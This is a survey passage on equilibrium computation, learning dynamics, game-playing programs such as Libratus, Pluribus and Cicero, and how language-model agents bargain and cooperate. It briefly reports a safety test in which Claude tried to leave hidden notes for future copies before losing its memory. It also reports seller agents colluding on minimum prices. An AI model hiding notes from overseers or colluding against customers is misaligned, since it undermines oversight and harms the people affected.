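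Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some fixed error no method can do much better. The proof assumes a PPAD version of the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the path problem takes close to exponential time. OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude refuted the original hypothesis in 2026 with faster algorithms for a standard logic problem. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, explain that this doesn't directly contradict Rubinstein's assumption, which already allows for speedups that large.

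Other work in 2026 strengthened the case that approximation is hard. OpenAI proved the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) states a version of it for circuits whose gates do approximate arithmetic, in which finding values that satisfy nearly all the gates is as hard as any problem in PPAD. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) used this conjecture and Rubinstein's assumption to show that the 2003 search is close to the best possible as ε shrinks. Halving the error roughly quadruples the exponent in the running time. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra generated the results.

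Polynomial-time methods can find approximate equilibria with larger errors. A simple one guarantees an error of at most 0.5. It starts with any action for the row player, finds the column player's best response to it, and then finds the row player's best response to that. The row player plays each of her two actions half the time, and the column player always plays his one action. His action is a best response to her first action, and her second action is a best response to his, so neither can gain more than 0.5 by switching.

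Researchers had lowered the guarantee to 1/3 by 2023. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) reduced it to about 0.30954, with an algorithm and proof that OpenAI's Codex developed.

An error of 0.31 is still very large. In Matching Pennies with payoffs of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the column player can show tails 80 per cent of the time while the row player tosses a fair coin, and this still counts as an approximate equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 4 instead of 5, mutual cooperation also counts, because defecting gains only a quarter of the range of payoffs. These guarantees are for the worst case, and the same algorithms may do much better on most games. Nobody knows whether a fast method could guarantee an error of, say, 0.05, because Rubinstein's theorem covers only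 some unspecified small error.

The error bound that a standard method guarantees gets worse as the number of players grows. With k players it is 1 − 1/k, or 0.9 for ten players. An error of 1 would allow any behaviour at all. Deng and colleagues prove, under Rubinstein's assumption, that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed error below 1 for every number of players.

### Learning rules that go round in circles

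Players who adjust to one another can fail to reach an equilibrium, even in a small game. This counts against a common defence of equilibrium, that players don't have to calculate it because they will get there by adjusting. One such game is a variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which the row player wins by showing the same move as the column player, and the column player wins by showing the move that beats the row player's.

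| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Paper | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Scissors | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players play each move a third of the time. Suppose instead that both use fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best response to the other's most common move so far and repeats their last move if there is a tie. If both start with rock, play goes as follows.

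| Rounds | Row shows | Column shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Row |
| 2–3 | Rock | Paper | Column |
| 4–7 | Paper | Paper | Row |
| 8–14 | Paper | Scissors | Column |
| 15–26 | Scissors | Scissors | Row |
| 27–45 | Scissors | Rock | Column |
| 46–74 | Rock | Rock | Row |
| 75–118 | Rock | Paper | Column |

Each run is longer than the one before, because a player must repeat a new move more times to outweigh the longer record before the other player reacts. The frequencies therefore keep swinging: the row player has played scissors 69 per cent of the time after 45 rounds, and rock 64 per cent of the time after 118. Lloyd Shapley discovered this kind of failure to settle in 1964.

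In zero-sum games, the frequencies of players' actions under fictitious play approach an equilibrium, but their behaviour from one round to the next may not. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites work on no-regret rules whose averages look good while the players' current strategies cycle or even behave chaotically.

### Rules that ignore the others' payoffs

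Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that a very broad class of learning rules can't always avoid these cycles. They call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. No smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule is sure to converge to equilibrium, even among games that each have only one equilibrium. This holds whether or not players are trying to increase their payoffs.

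In one of their examples, three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability one half.

1. Change player 3's payoffs slightly, so that player 3 is now indifferent when player 1 chooses heads 52 per cent of the time. The new equilibrium has player 1 at 52 per cent and the others still at 50.
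2. A rule that converges must leave player 1 at rest there.
3. Player 1's rule can't take account of player 3's payoffs, so it must also leave player 1 at rest at 52 per cent in the original game, when the others are at 50.
4. The same argument applies to every player and every small change. Near the equilibrium, no player's drift away from 50 per cent produces any direct correction by that player.
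5. A rule that draws play in from all sides shrinks any small region around the equilibrium. The rate of shrinkage is the sum of the three players' direct corrections, which is zero, so the rule can't do this.

Hart and Mas-Colell point out that an uncoupled rule uses exactly the knowledge in Aumann and Brandenburger's condition for choices to be in equilibrium. That knowledge is enough to keep rational players in an equilibrium but not to bring them to one.

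The theorem has exceptions. In a zero-sum game, a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's, and some uncoupled rules converge. Other uncoupled rules, such as regret matching based on conditional regret, lead to correlated equilibria in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell found in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium with certainty, if the game has one. But they search by trial and error, and ten players with ten actions each have ten billion combinations to search.

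### A game where every rule falls short

Milionis and colleagues removed the restriction on information. They considered every deterministic rule that moves players continuously from their current strategies to new ones, including rules that use every player's payoffs. They found a game with three actions for each player in which no such rule leads to exactly the Nash equilibria.

The equilibria of this game form a closed loop, while the space of all strategy combinations is solid. A rule that drew every starting point onto the loop and kept play there would gradually squeeze a solid object into a ring without tearing it, which is impossible. So either some starting points lead elsewhere, or tiny errors can carry players away from an equilibrium and eventually back to it. The second possibility matters because Milionis and colleagues require a rule to withstand arbitrarily small errors.

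Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that without that requirement, the trivial rule of choosing one equilibrium and moving straight towards it works in every game. The loop also depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost no games have. Changing the payoffs slightly breaks the loop into separate equilibria, and the trivial rule then meets the requirement too. Milionis and colleagues partly answer this by targeting the set of approximate equilibria, for which the impossibility still holds after small changes to the payoffs. Their calculations suggest that it holds for errors up to about 0.09.

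The trivial rule requires players to already know the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues prove that even one step of the rule is as hard to compute as the equilibrium, because the step's direction defines a line, and finding an equilibrium on a given line takes only polynomial time.

They conjecture that the same problem is unavoidable: if players could quickly compute each step of some rule that converges in every game, every problem in PPAD would have a fast solution. This doesn't follow from the earlier hardness results, because a rule whose steps are quick to compute might still need exponentially many of them. Biggar and colleagues proved a weaker version, for rules that come with an easily computed measure of progress, and gave reasons to expect that the usual methods can't prove the full conjecture. No one yet knows of a rule that converges in every game and whose steps are quick to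 compute.

### Agents that can hold back computation

Limits on computation can also leave a game with no equilibrium. *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) studies agents that commit to a sequence of actions and repeat it forever. It measures an agent's computing power by the length of the sequence it can repeat, since a machine with finite memory and no randomness must eventually repeat itself.

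If agents have to use all their power, small differences in power can help them reach an equilibrium. Suppose one agent in Matching Pennies repeats a sequence of two actions and the other a sequence of three. Over six rounds, each action in one sequence meets each action in the other exactly once, so average payoffs are the same as if each agent picked independently at random from its own sequence. With longer sequences of slightly different lengths, agents can come as close as they like to an equilibrium. But if both sequences have the same length, either agent can win every round by fitting its sequence to the other's, so no equilibrium is possible.

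Li and Deng then let agents use shorter sequences than their computing power allows. With payoffs of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, at least one agent can always gain 1/3 or more by changing its sequence. The agent with the longer sequence could switch to one of the same length as the other's and win every round. If it currently averages less than 2/3, switching gains it more than 1/3. If it averages at least 2/3, the other agent averages at most 1/3 and can raise this to at least 2/3 by reversing all its actions. This holds however much computing power the agents have, because the argument works for sequences of any length.

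The result assumes that a deviating agent can respond to the other's exact sequence. A real opponent may not know that sequence, and a long one generated from a secret starting point can be as unpredictable in practice as coin flips. Agents can also use hardware that produces random numbers. The theorem therefore matters mainly for agents whose output others can predict, such as copies of a program that all start from the same settings.

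### What this means for prediction and advice

Critics argue that an equilibrium nobody can find is a poor prediction and poor advice. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with an account of the original hardness proof, questions how people trading in a market could find an equilibrium that a computer can't. Their task is harder than the computer's because they also have to find the equilibrium without central coordination.

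The commentary also gives several replies. The hardness proofs concern the most difficult games as the number of actions grows, and a game designed to defeat an algorithm may look nothing like a real one. Some methods find equilibria of randomly generated games with high probability, and others work well on large collections of test games. The simplex algorithm for linear programs is a good precedent, since it is slow in the worst case but fast in everyday use. Programs have also come close to equilibrium in very large zero-sum games such as poker.

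In a potential game, any player who improves their own payoff also raises a single quantity shared by the whole game, so players who take turns improving eventually stop at an equilibrium. Choosing routes through traffic is often a game of this kind. But hard cases also arise outside artificial games. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* lists PPAD-completeness results for competitive markets, fair division, and first- and second-price auctions. These results also concern worst cases, so they don't show that a typical auction is hard.

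The objection is therefore weak for small games, zero-sum games and potential games, and much stronger for large general-sum games with no special structure. It also affects advice differently from prediction. A company with a large computer might find an equilibrium of one important game, but in a general-sum game this helps only if the others play their parts in the same equilibrium. Players who use different approximate methods may well arrive at different equilibria. A best response to a forecast is far easier to compute, taking about a million multiplications when each side has 1,000 actions. Computational limits therefore favour Kadane and Larkey's advice wherever the player has a reasonable forecast.

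Biggar and colleagues suggest predicting where play ends up under replicator dynamics, even if that is a cycle, instead of predicting an equilibrium. Under these dynamics, actions that do better than average become more common. This approach could predict the behavior of a population of simple learners well. It gives a single player less guidance, because a player who can foresee a cycle should exploit it instead of joining in.

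Evidence about real games would do more to settle the dispute than another worst-case theorem. Researchers could take payoffs from actual auctions, markets and road networks, increase the number of actions, and record how fast the best algorithms' running time grows. They could also let agents adjust to one another in the same games and measure how much each could gain by deviating. If those gains soon fell to one or two per cent of the stakes, equilibrium would be a good prediction even if the worst cases are hard to compute. For the evidence to support equilibrium as advice, teams working separately would also have to arrive at the same one.

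## Whether equilibrium strategies win: evidence from game-playing programs

Poker is a good test of equilibrium as practical advice, because it has clear scores and professionals who play it for a living.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Even with fixed bet sizes, two-player Texas hold'em has nearly 10¹⁸ possible states. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind most strong poker programs since. A program plays against itself and keeps a separate record of regret for every decision it might face. Each decision is defined by what the player can see, which is her own cards, the cards on the table and the bets so far. At each decision the program uses regret matching, which chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret.

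Suppose two players each put in one chip and draw one card from a deck of three: a jack, a queen and a king. The higher card wins. One player has the queen, and her opponent bets one more chip. She loses 1 chip if she folds, and wins or loses 2 if she calls. She currently calls half the time.

| Opponent bets with | Calling earns | Folding earns | Her current strategy earns | Chance of facing the bet | Regret added for calling | Regret added for folding |
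|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King or jack | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| King only | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | 1/2 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The method multiplies each regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's strategy lead to this decision. The regret is called "counterfactual" because the method leaves out the probability of the player's own earlier choices, as if she had been trying to reach this decision. If the opponent bluffs with every jack, she learns to call more often, which makes bluffing less profitable. Calling and folding are equally good for her when the opponent bets every king and one jack in three.

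Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decisions, so a program can reduce each one independently. In a zero-sum game, low regret for both players then gives an approximate equilibrium. One player's gains are the other's losses, so their actual earnings cancel out when we add their average regrets. If both average regrets are below ε, the most she could earn against his average strategy plus the most he could earn against hers is below 2ε. Neither player can then gain as much as 2ε by switching from their average strategy. In other games the payoffs don't cancel and the proof fails.

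Zinkevich and colleagues made the calculation manageable by grouping similar hands, which reduced the game to about 1.6 trillion states. Two billion rounds of self-play took less than 14 days on four processors. The resulting strategy would lose only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet more per hand against a worst-case opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. This figure, called the strategy's exploitability, covers only opponents who also play the simplified game.

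### Two-player matches against professionals

Players in no-limit poker can bet any amount they have, and the two-player game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. The program Claudico lost to professionals in 2015. Its successors did better by calculating, during play, a detailed strategy for the situation they had reached. The results below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin.

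*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes matches between a poker program of that name and 33 professionals from 17 countries. The program won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 44,852 hands, or 486 after an adjustment for luck. Eleven of the professionals finished the 3,000 hands they were asked to play, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

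In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Brown and Sandholm (2017), played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in two-player no-limit poker. It beat all four, winning an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand overall. Its margin was smaller than DeepStack's, but Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in this form of the game.

Neither program depended on finding its opponents' weaknesses. Libratus did calculate responses overnight to the bet sizes its opponents had used most, but these were mainly repairs to its own approximate equilibrium and would work against anyone.

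Winning matches doesn't show that a strategy is close to equilibrium, so Moravčík and colleagues also used a technique called local best response, which uses a program's probabilities for each action to search for profitable replies. It gives a lower bound on how much the program could lose to the strongest possible opponent.

| Strategy | Loss to local best response |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 4,675 |
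| Slumbot (2016) | 4,020 |
| Act1 (2016) | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |
| DeepStack | None found |

The first three were competition programs, and an opponent who knew their strategies could win more from them than from someone who folded every hand. The match between Slumbot and Act1 did not reveal these flaws, because the two programs finished almost level.

Approximate equilibrium play suits two-player poker for two reasons. The minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium player who alternates seats will not lose on average against any opponent. Opponents also have many chances to make mistakes that lose money against an equilibrium strategy. In the three-card game, for example, someone who calls a bet with the jack loses 2 when folding would have lost 1, and the equilibrium player profits without having to notice the mistake. The matches are strong evidence that playing an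 equilibrium strategy is good advice here, but they don't show whether a program that studied its opponents would have won more.

### What a player gives up by not losing

Rock-Paper-Scissors has the same guarantee, but opponents can't make such mistakes because every move breaks even against the equilibrium mix. Shoham and colleagues describe a 2005 tournament in Toronto with 495 entrants. The winner, a lawyer named Andrew Bergel, claimed to read opponents' minds and didn't believe in planning throws before meeting them. An equilibrium player would have had an even chance in each match. Winning a straight knockout of that size takes about nine wins in a row, so that player's chance of winning the tournament would have been about 1 in 512, no better than the average entrant's.

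Suppose an opponent plays Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. With payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, Paper earns an average of 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25 a round, Rock earns 0 and Scissors earns −0.25. The equilibrium mix earns 0, so over 1,000 rounds its expected score is 250 points lower than that of always playing Paper.

A player who always chooses Paper loses every round if the opponent switches to Scissors. She can limit the risk by choosing Paper only some of the time and using the equilibrium mix otherwise.

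| Share of rounds set aside for Paper | Average against the Rock-heavy opponent | Average if the opponent switches to Scissors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| 100% | 0.25 | −1 |

At every level she risks four times what she hopes to gain, so exploiting is worthwhile in a given round only if she thinks the chance that the opponent has switched is below one in five. She also first needs evidence of the bias. After 20 rounds this opponent will have played Rock about ten times, but an equilibrium player would play Rock at least ten times in about 9 per cent of 20-round runs.

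Brown and Sandholm gave this risk as their reason for not having Libratus exploit its opponents. They mention one exception, a conservative family of techniques that gamble only with what the opponent has already given away through mistakes. These techniques can work in poker, but not in Rock-Paper-Scissors, where no move gives anything away to an equilibrium player and so there is never anything to gamble with.

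Shoham and colleagues did not reject equilibrium altogether. They expected that two people playing Rock-Paper-Scissors would end up close to equilibrium if they played for long enough, and in 2006 they already named poker as a complex game where approximate equilibria had been useful.

### Strong play that others can still exploit

Self-play has since produced strong programs for other two-player games with hidden information. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an estimate of 10⁵³⁵ possible states. DeepNash learns to play Stratego using a version of replicator dynamics. Because these dynamics can cycle, it adds a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy so that play settles down, then updates the reference and repeats. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with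 Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash reached the top three on Gravon, an online platform where people play the game.

The cost of training such programs has fallen. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that combines self-play with search during the game. Training it cost a few thousand dollars. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a program to play Generals.io, a real-time strategy game, in seven days on four graphics processors, rewarding it only for winning (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

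Results like these don't show how a program would do against an opponent trained to beat it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* with DORA, a program that learned a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy by self-play. DORA scored 78 per cent over 26 games against top human players, after an adjustment for luck. But when the researchers trained other programs to exploit DORA, the best of them won 90.5 per cent of the time. Similarly, programs for the video games StarCraft 2 and Dota 2 beat top players at first, then lost to people who had gained experience against them.

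An agent can therefore play far from equilibrium and still beat the best humans at a two-player zero-sum game. Staying close to equilibrium matters more when opponents can study the agent for a long time or train a program against a copy of it.

### Six-player poker

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees anything, even if the payoffs add up to zero. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player chooses a point on a ring, aiming to be as far from the others as possible. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but the ring can be divided evenly in infinitely many ways. If each player chooses a point from a different equilibrium, they may end up next to each other.

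Brown and Sandholm designed Pluribus, their six-player poker program, to beat people rather than to satisfy a game-theoretic solution concept. Pluribus calculated its basic strategy in eight days with counterfactual regret minimisation, using about $144 worth of computing time. During play it searched for improvements, taking into account that each player might switch among four ways of playing the rest of the hand. It did not adapt to individual opponents.

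| Format | Hands | Average win per hand | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

Both results are statistically significant on a one-sided test, though the first not by much. No theorem implies that Pluribus should have won. Its success is good evidence for the method but weaker evidence for equilibrium, since nobody knows how close its strategy is to an equilibrium. Poker may also be an unusually favourable case, because the rules forbid players to cooperate and so a newcomer doesn't have to fit in with anyone else's plans.

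### Diplomacy and human conventions

In full Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Only one can win, but they need one another's help. A unit attacks more strongly if another unit supports it, and the supporting unit can belong to a different player. The support works only if it exactly matches the attack, and everyone reveals their orders simultaneously. In the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they have to guess which attack a partner is planning.

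Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA for this version, again without human data, and tested it against SearchBot, a program based on records of human games. An equal share of the score would be 14.3 per cent.

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

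Each type of program does badly when all the other players are of a different type, and a DORA does badly even among DORAs that trained separately. This suggests that the training runs reached different equilibria, as separately trained Hanabi programs developed different conventions. More computing power would not solve the problem, because nothing in self-play favours the conventions that people use.

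The next program, Diplodocus, learned those conventions from records of human games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a model to imitate people. They then had each simulated player maximise

expected score − λ × (distance from the imitation model),

where the distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Once the calculation settles, a player chooses action a with a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where τ(a) is the imitation model's probability for a and Q(a) is its expected score.

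Suppose people choose one order 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, but the rarer order would raise the expected score by 0.1. A player with λ = 0.1 chooses the rarer order 23 per cent of the time, and a player with λ = 0.01 chooses it almost always. Diplodocus assumes that λ varies among the other players, so that some play much as people do and others mostly pursue a high score. It uses a very low λ for its own moves, so it mostly chooses the orders that it expects to score best against the play it predicts.

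In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. Each program played 50 games.

| Program | How it treats the other players | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | As playing its own self-play equilibrium | 13% | 3% |
| BRBot | As playing exactly like the imitation model | 23% | 4% |
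| Diplodocus-Low | As mixing human habits with pursuit of a high score | 26% | 4% |
| Diplodocus-High | The same, but closer to human habits in training | 27% | 4% |

BRBot, the best response to a model of people, did much better than self-play. The tournament was too small to separate BRBot clearly from Diplodocus, but in a larger test against other programs BRBot scored 18 per cent, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 per cent. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the imitation model, which makes bad moves more often than good human players do, so BRBot learned to rely on mistakes that its opponents didn't make.

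Cicero extended this approach to the full game, where players negotiate in private conversations. It combined a language model with a planner that penalised departures from a prediction of how people would play, based on their messages to one another. It used the conversations to infer the other players' intentions and wrote messages to further its own plans. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game.

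When players need each other's help, the evidence favours starting from how the others actually behave. Equilibrium reasoning is still useful for predicting how competent people will improve on their habits, and Diplodocus uses it for this, but human data determined which equilibrium to look for.

### An experiment that would separate the two kinds of advice

The Diplomacy tournament came close to a direct test of equilibrium play against opponent modelling, because DORA and BRBot used the same type of neural network. But it barely tested the main risk of an exploiting strategy, which is that opponents will learn its weaknesses. The human players were anonymous and couldn't tell which of their opponents was a program, so they had little chance to learn BRBot's.

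A better experiment would give three programs the same network and computing power. One would play an approximate equilibrium learned from self-play, another would play a best response to a model of human players, and the third would use Diplodocus's compromise. Each would play long matches of two-player poker, six-player poker and no-press Diplomacy against identified opponents who could study its past games and earned more for beating it. The researchers would compare scores early and late in each match. If opponents learn quickly, the best-responding program should start ahead in two-player poker and then fall behind the equilibrium program. In Diplomacy, the equilibrium program should do badly from the start, unless people learn its conventions.

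The poker matches would have to be long. Pluribus's standard error was 25 after 10,000 hands, even with the adjustment for luck. Detecting a difference of 20 between two programs with reasonable confidence would take about 125,000 hands from each, slightly more than Libratus played in its match.

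## How language-model agents behave with one another

Poker and Diplomacy programs are each trained for one game, whose rules define success. Language-model agents get their goals from a few sentences of instructions, and they meet one another in situations that nobody trained them for, such as haggling over a used bicycle or sharing a budget. Which earlier advice suits them depends on whether they best-respond, coordinate or return favours.

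### How they differ from human players

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that AI agents may be able to read one another's code and control their own memories. For example, an agent might choose not to record a threat so that the threat can't influence it later. It might also leave messages for its future self. In one safety test they cite, Claude expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for later copies.

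An owner can also choose an agent's preferences. In Chicken, if one owner makes an agent so averse to swerving that it always goes straight, and the other driver knows this, the other driver will swerve and the owner will get 7. But if both owners do this, the agents will crash and both owners will get 0. Hadfield and Koh warn of a similar race to the bottom when people design agents to bargain for them.

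A conjecture based on an agent's past behaviour is less reliable if its owner can rewrite its instructions overnight. But copies of one model come closer than people to having a common prior, because they learned from the same data and differ only in what people have told them since. It is less clear that they have stable payoffs, which most of the earlier positions assume. Hadfield and Koh cite several studies in which language models chose as if they were maximising expected utility, but also work that casts doubt on whether their preferences are stable.

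Thumm (2026), in *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games*, argues that solution concepts built on mutual best responses don't fit such agents at all. In the model, a leader moves first and a follower responds, and each can act on instinct, deliberately, or by reflecting on what its instinct suggests. In 50 randomly generated games and five hand-made ones, each run ten times, total payoffs were the same as in the ordinary theory, although instinct might have been expected to help sometimes, for instance by leading two players to cooperate. A follower who best-responds considers only what the leader did, not how the leader came to do it.

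Thumm concludes that a theory of AI agents must allow for agents that keep failing to best-respond. But the tests involved no language models, so they show what follows from assuming best responses, but not whether language models make them. Quantal-response models already allow for lasting mistakes without giving up equilibrium.

### Repeated games with small payoff tables

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 and other models of that period play short repeated games against one another, simple programmed strategies and people. GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. But after the other player defected once, GPT-4 kept defecting, even when that player cooperated from then on. This is the best response to a program that always cooperates, but it does badly against Tit-for-Tat.

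GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. Suppose a match pays 2 to the player who prefers that option and 1 to the other, and a mismatch pays nothing. Players who take turns getting their favourite average 1.5 each. When the other player alternated between the options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, which would average 1 with these payoffs. It could predict the alternation when asked, but it didn't act on the prediction. It coordinated better when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

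GPT-4 also became more forgiving after reading that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. This is reasonable, because information about an opponent should affect what a player expects that opponent to do. A change that adds no information is a better test of whether wording matters, and Akata and colleagues found that the main patterns persisted through several checks of this kind. But Claude Sonnet 5 bid far too low in a second-price auction after researchers reworded the rules, as described earlier. Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) also cites a study in which four leading models changed a moral judgment in between 0 and 22 per cent of cases when the same considerations came in a different order, though this study tested moral judgments rather than moves in a game.

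Newer models can also fail to cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agents could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which cut everyone's rewards. Superrational players would have realised that they were going to choose alike and cooperated, but these agents apparently didn't take that into account. Their play may still have been strategic, because permanent defection is the only equilibrium outcome if the players know which round is the last. Kang's copies of Qwen 3.5 kept up a cooperative pattern only when they planned ahead and had reason to expect it from each other.

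### Bargaining over a price

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested bargaining on a larger scale, with five models from 2025 buying and selling 600 items. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, which made 25 pairings and 15,000 negotiations. Each seller had a secret minimum price and each buyer a secret maximum, and they had ten rounds to agree. For 400 of the items, some price would have benefited both.

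The table shows how much of the possible gain each model captured on those 400 items, calculated by multiplying its average share when it made a deal by how often it made one.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Sellers did better partly because they named the first price. OpenAI's o3 asked for about three times its minimum on average, while the other models asked for about twice theirs. It then lowered its price quickly enough to close 95.6 per cent of its sales. Conceding quickly did not secure agreement for buyers. As a buyer, o3 conceded most slowly and closed the most deals, 98 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and closed the fewest.

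Suppose the seller's minimum is 100 and the buyer's maximum is 200. At the average shares in the tournament, an o3 seller would get a price of about 188 from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 168 from another o3. A buyer who had studied o3 and expected it to open at three times its minimum could infer the minimum, hold out for a lower price, and might do much better. The results therefore show only which habits worked against these five models.

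Some models broke a basic rule of rational bargaining by accepting deals that left them worse off than walking away, which would have guaranteed a payoff of zero. On the 200 items where no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 for less than its minimum price in 11.5 per cent of negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5 per cent of its negotiations with o3 buyers, while o3 never did when the buyer was also o3.

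Every model's instructions recommended ambitious opening offers and gradually shrinking concessions. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how well each model followed that advice. Bergemann and colleagues could test this by repeating the tournament without the advice.

Other studies disagree about how much instructions matter. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each sent an agent to trade a book for them. Anthropic then reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran over 180,000 negotiations between agents with prompts written by competition entrants. Warmer agents got better outcomes, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.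 This doesn't necessarily conflict with Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure as a buyer, since an agent can be friendly without conceding quickly.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared language models with 216 people and with purpose-built Bayesian agents in the same multiplayer trading game. The Bayesian agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals that the others often rejected. People and language models earned similar amounts, although the language models traded more conservatively. These results give some support to Kadane and Larkey's advice and suggest that these language models did not follow it very well.

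Someone choosing a language model to bargain for them can treat each model as a strategy. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues analyse bargaining this way in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* and look for equilibria in the choice of model. A model's average result over a tournament can be misleading here, because a model that profits from weak opponents will do less well once nobody uses those opponents.

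### Pricing, pooled information and conflicting goals

Anthropic also had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each paying the same wholesale price and aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Without the channel, they still used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

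An agreement to keep prices high can be an equilibrium. Suppose four sellers pay 10 for an item and charge 14, and 100 customers divide evenly among them. Each seller earns 100 a round. A seller that charges slightly less attracts every customer and earns almost 400 that round, but earns nothing afterwards if the others respond by cutting their prices to 10 for good. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, keeping to the agreement is worth 100/(1 − δ), which is at least 400 when δ is 3/4 or more. For n sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/n, so it rises from 2/3 with three sellers to 7/8 with eight. The agents may therefore have been playing very well by their own standards, at their customers' expense.

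In another experiment the agents had no conflict of interest, yet most did badly. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, and could discuss the decision before voting. For example, all four agents might know the same two good things about the first candidate, while each knows a different good thing about the second. Each agent alone knows more in favour of the first candidate, but together they know four good things about the second and only two about the first.

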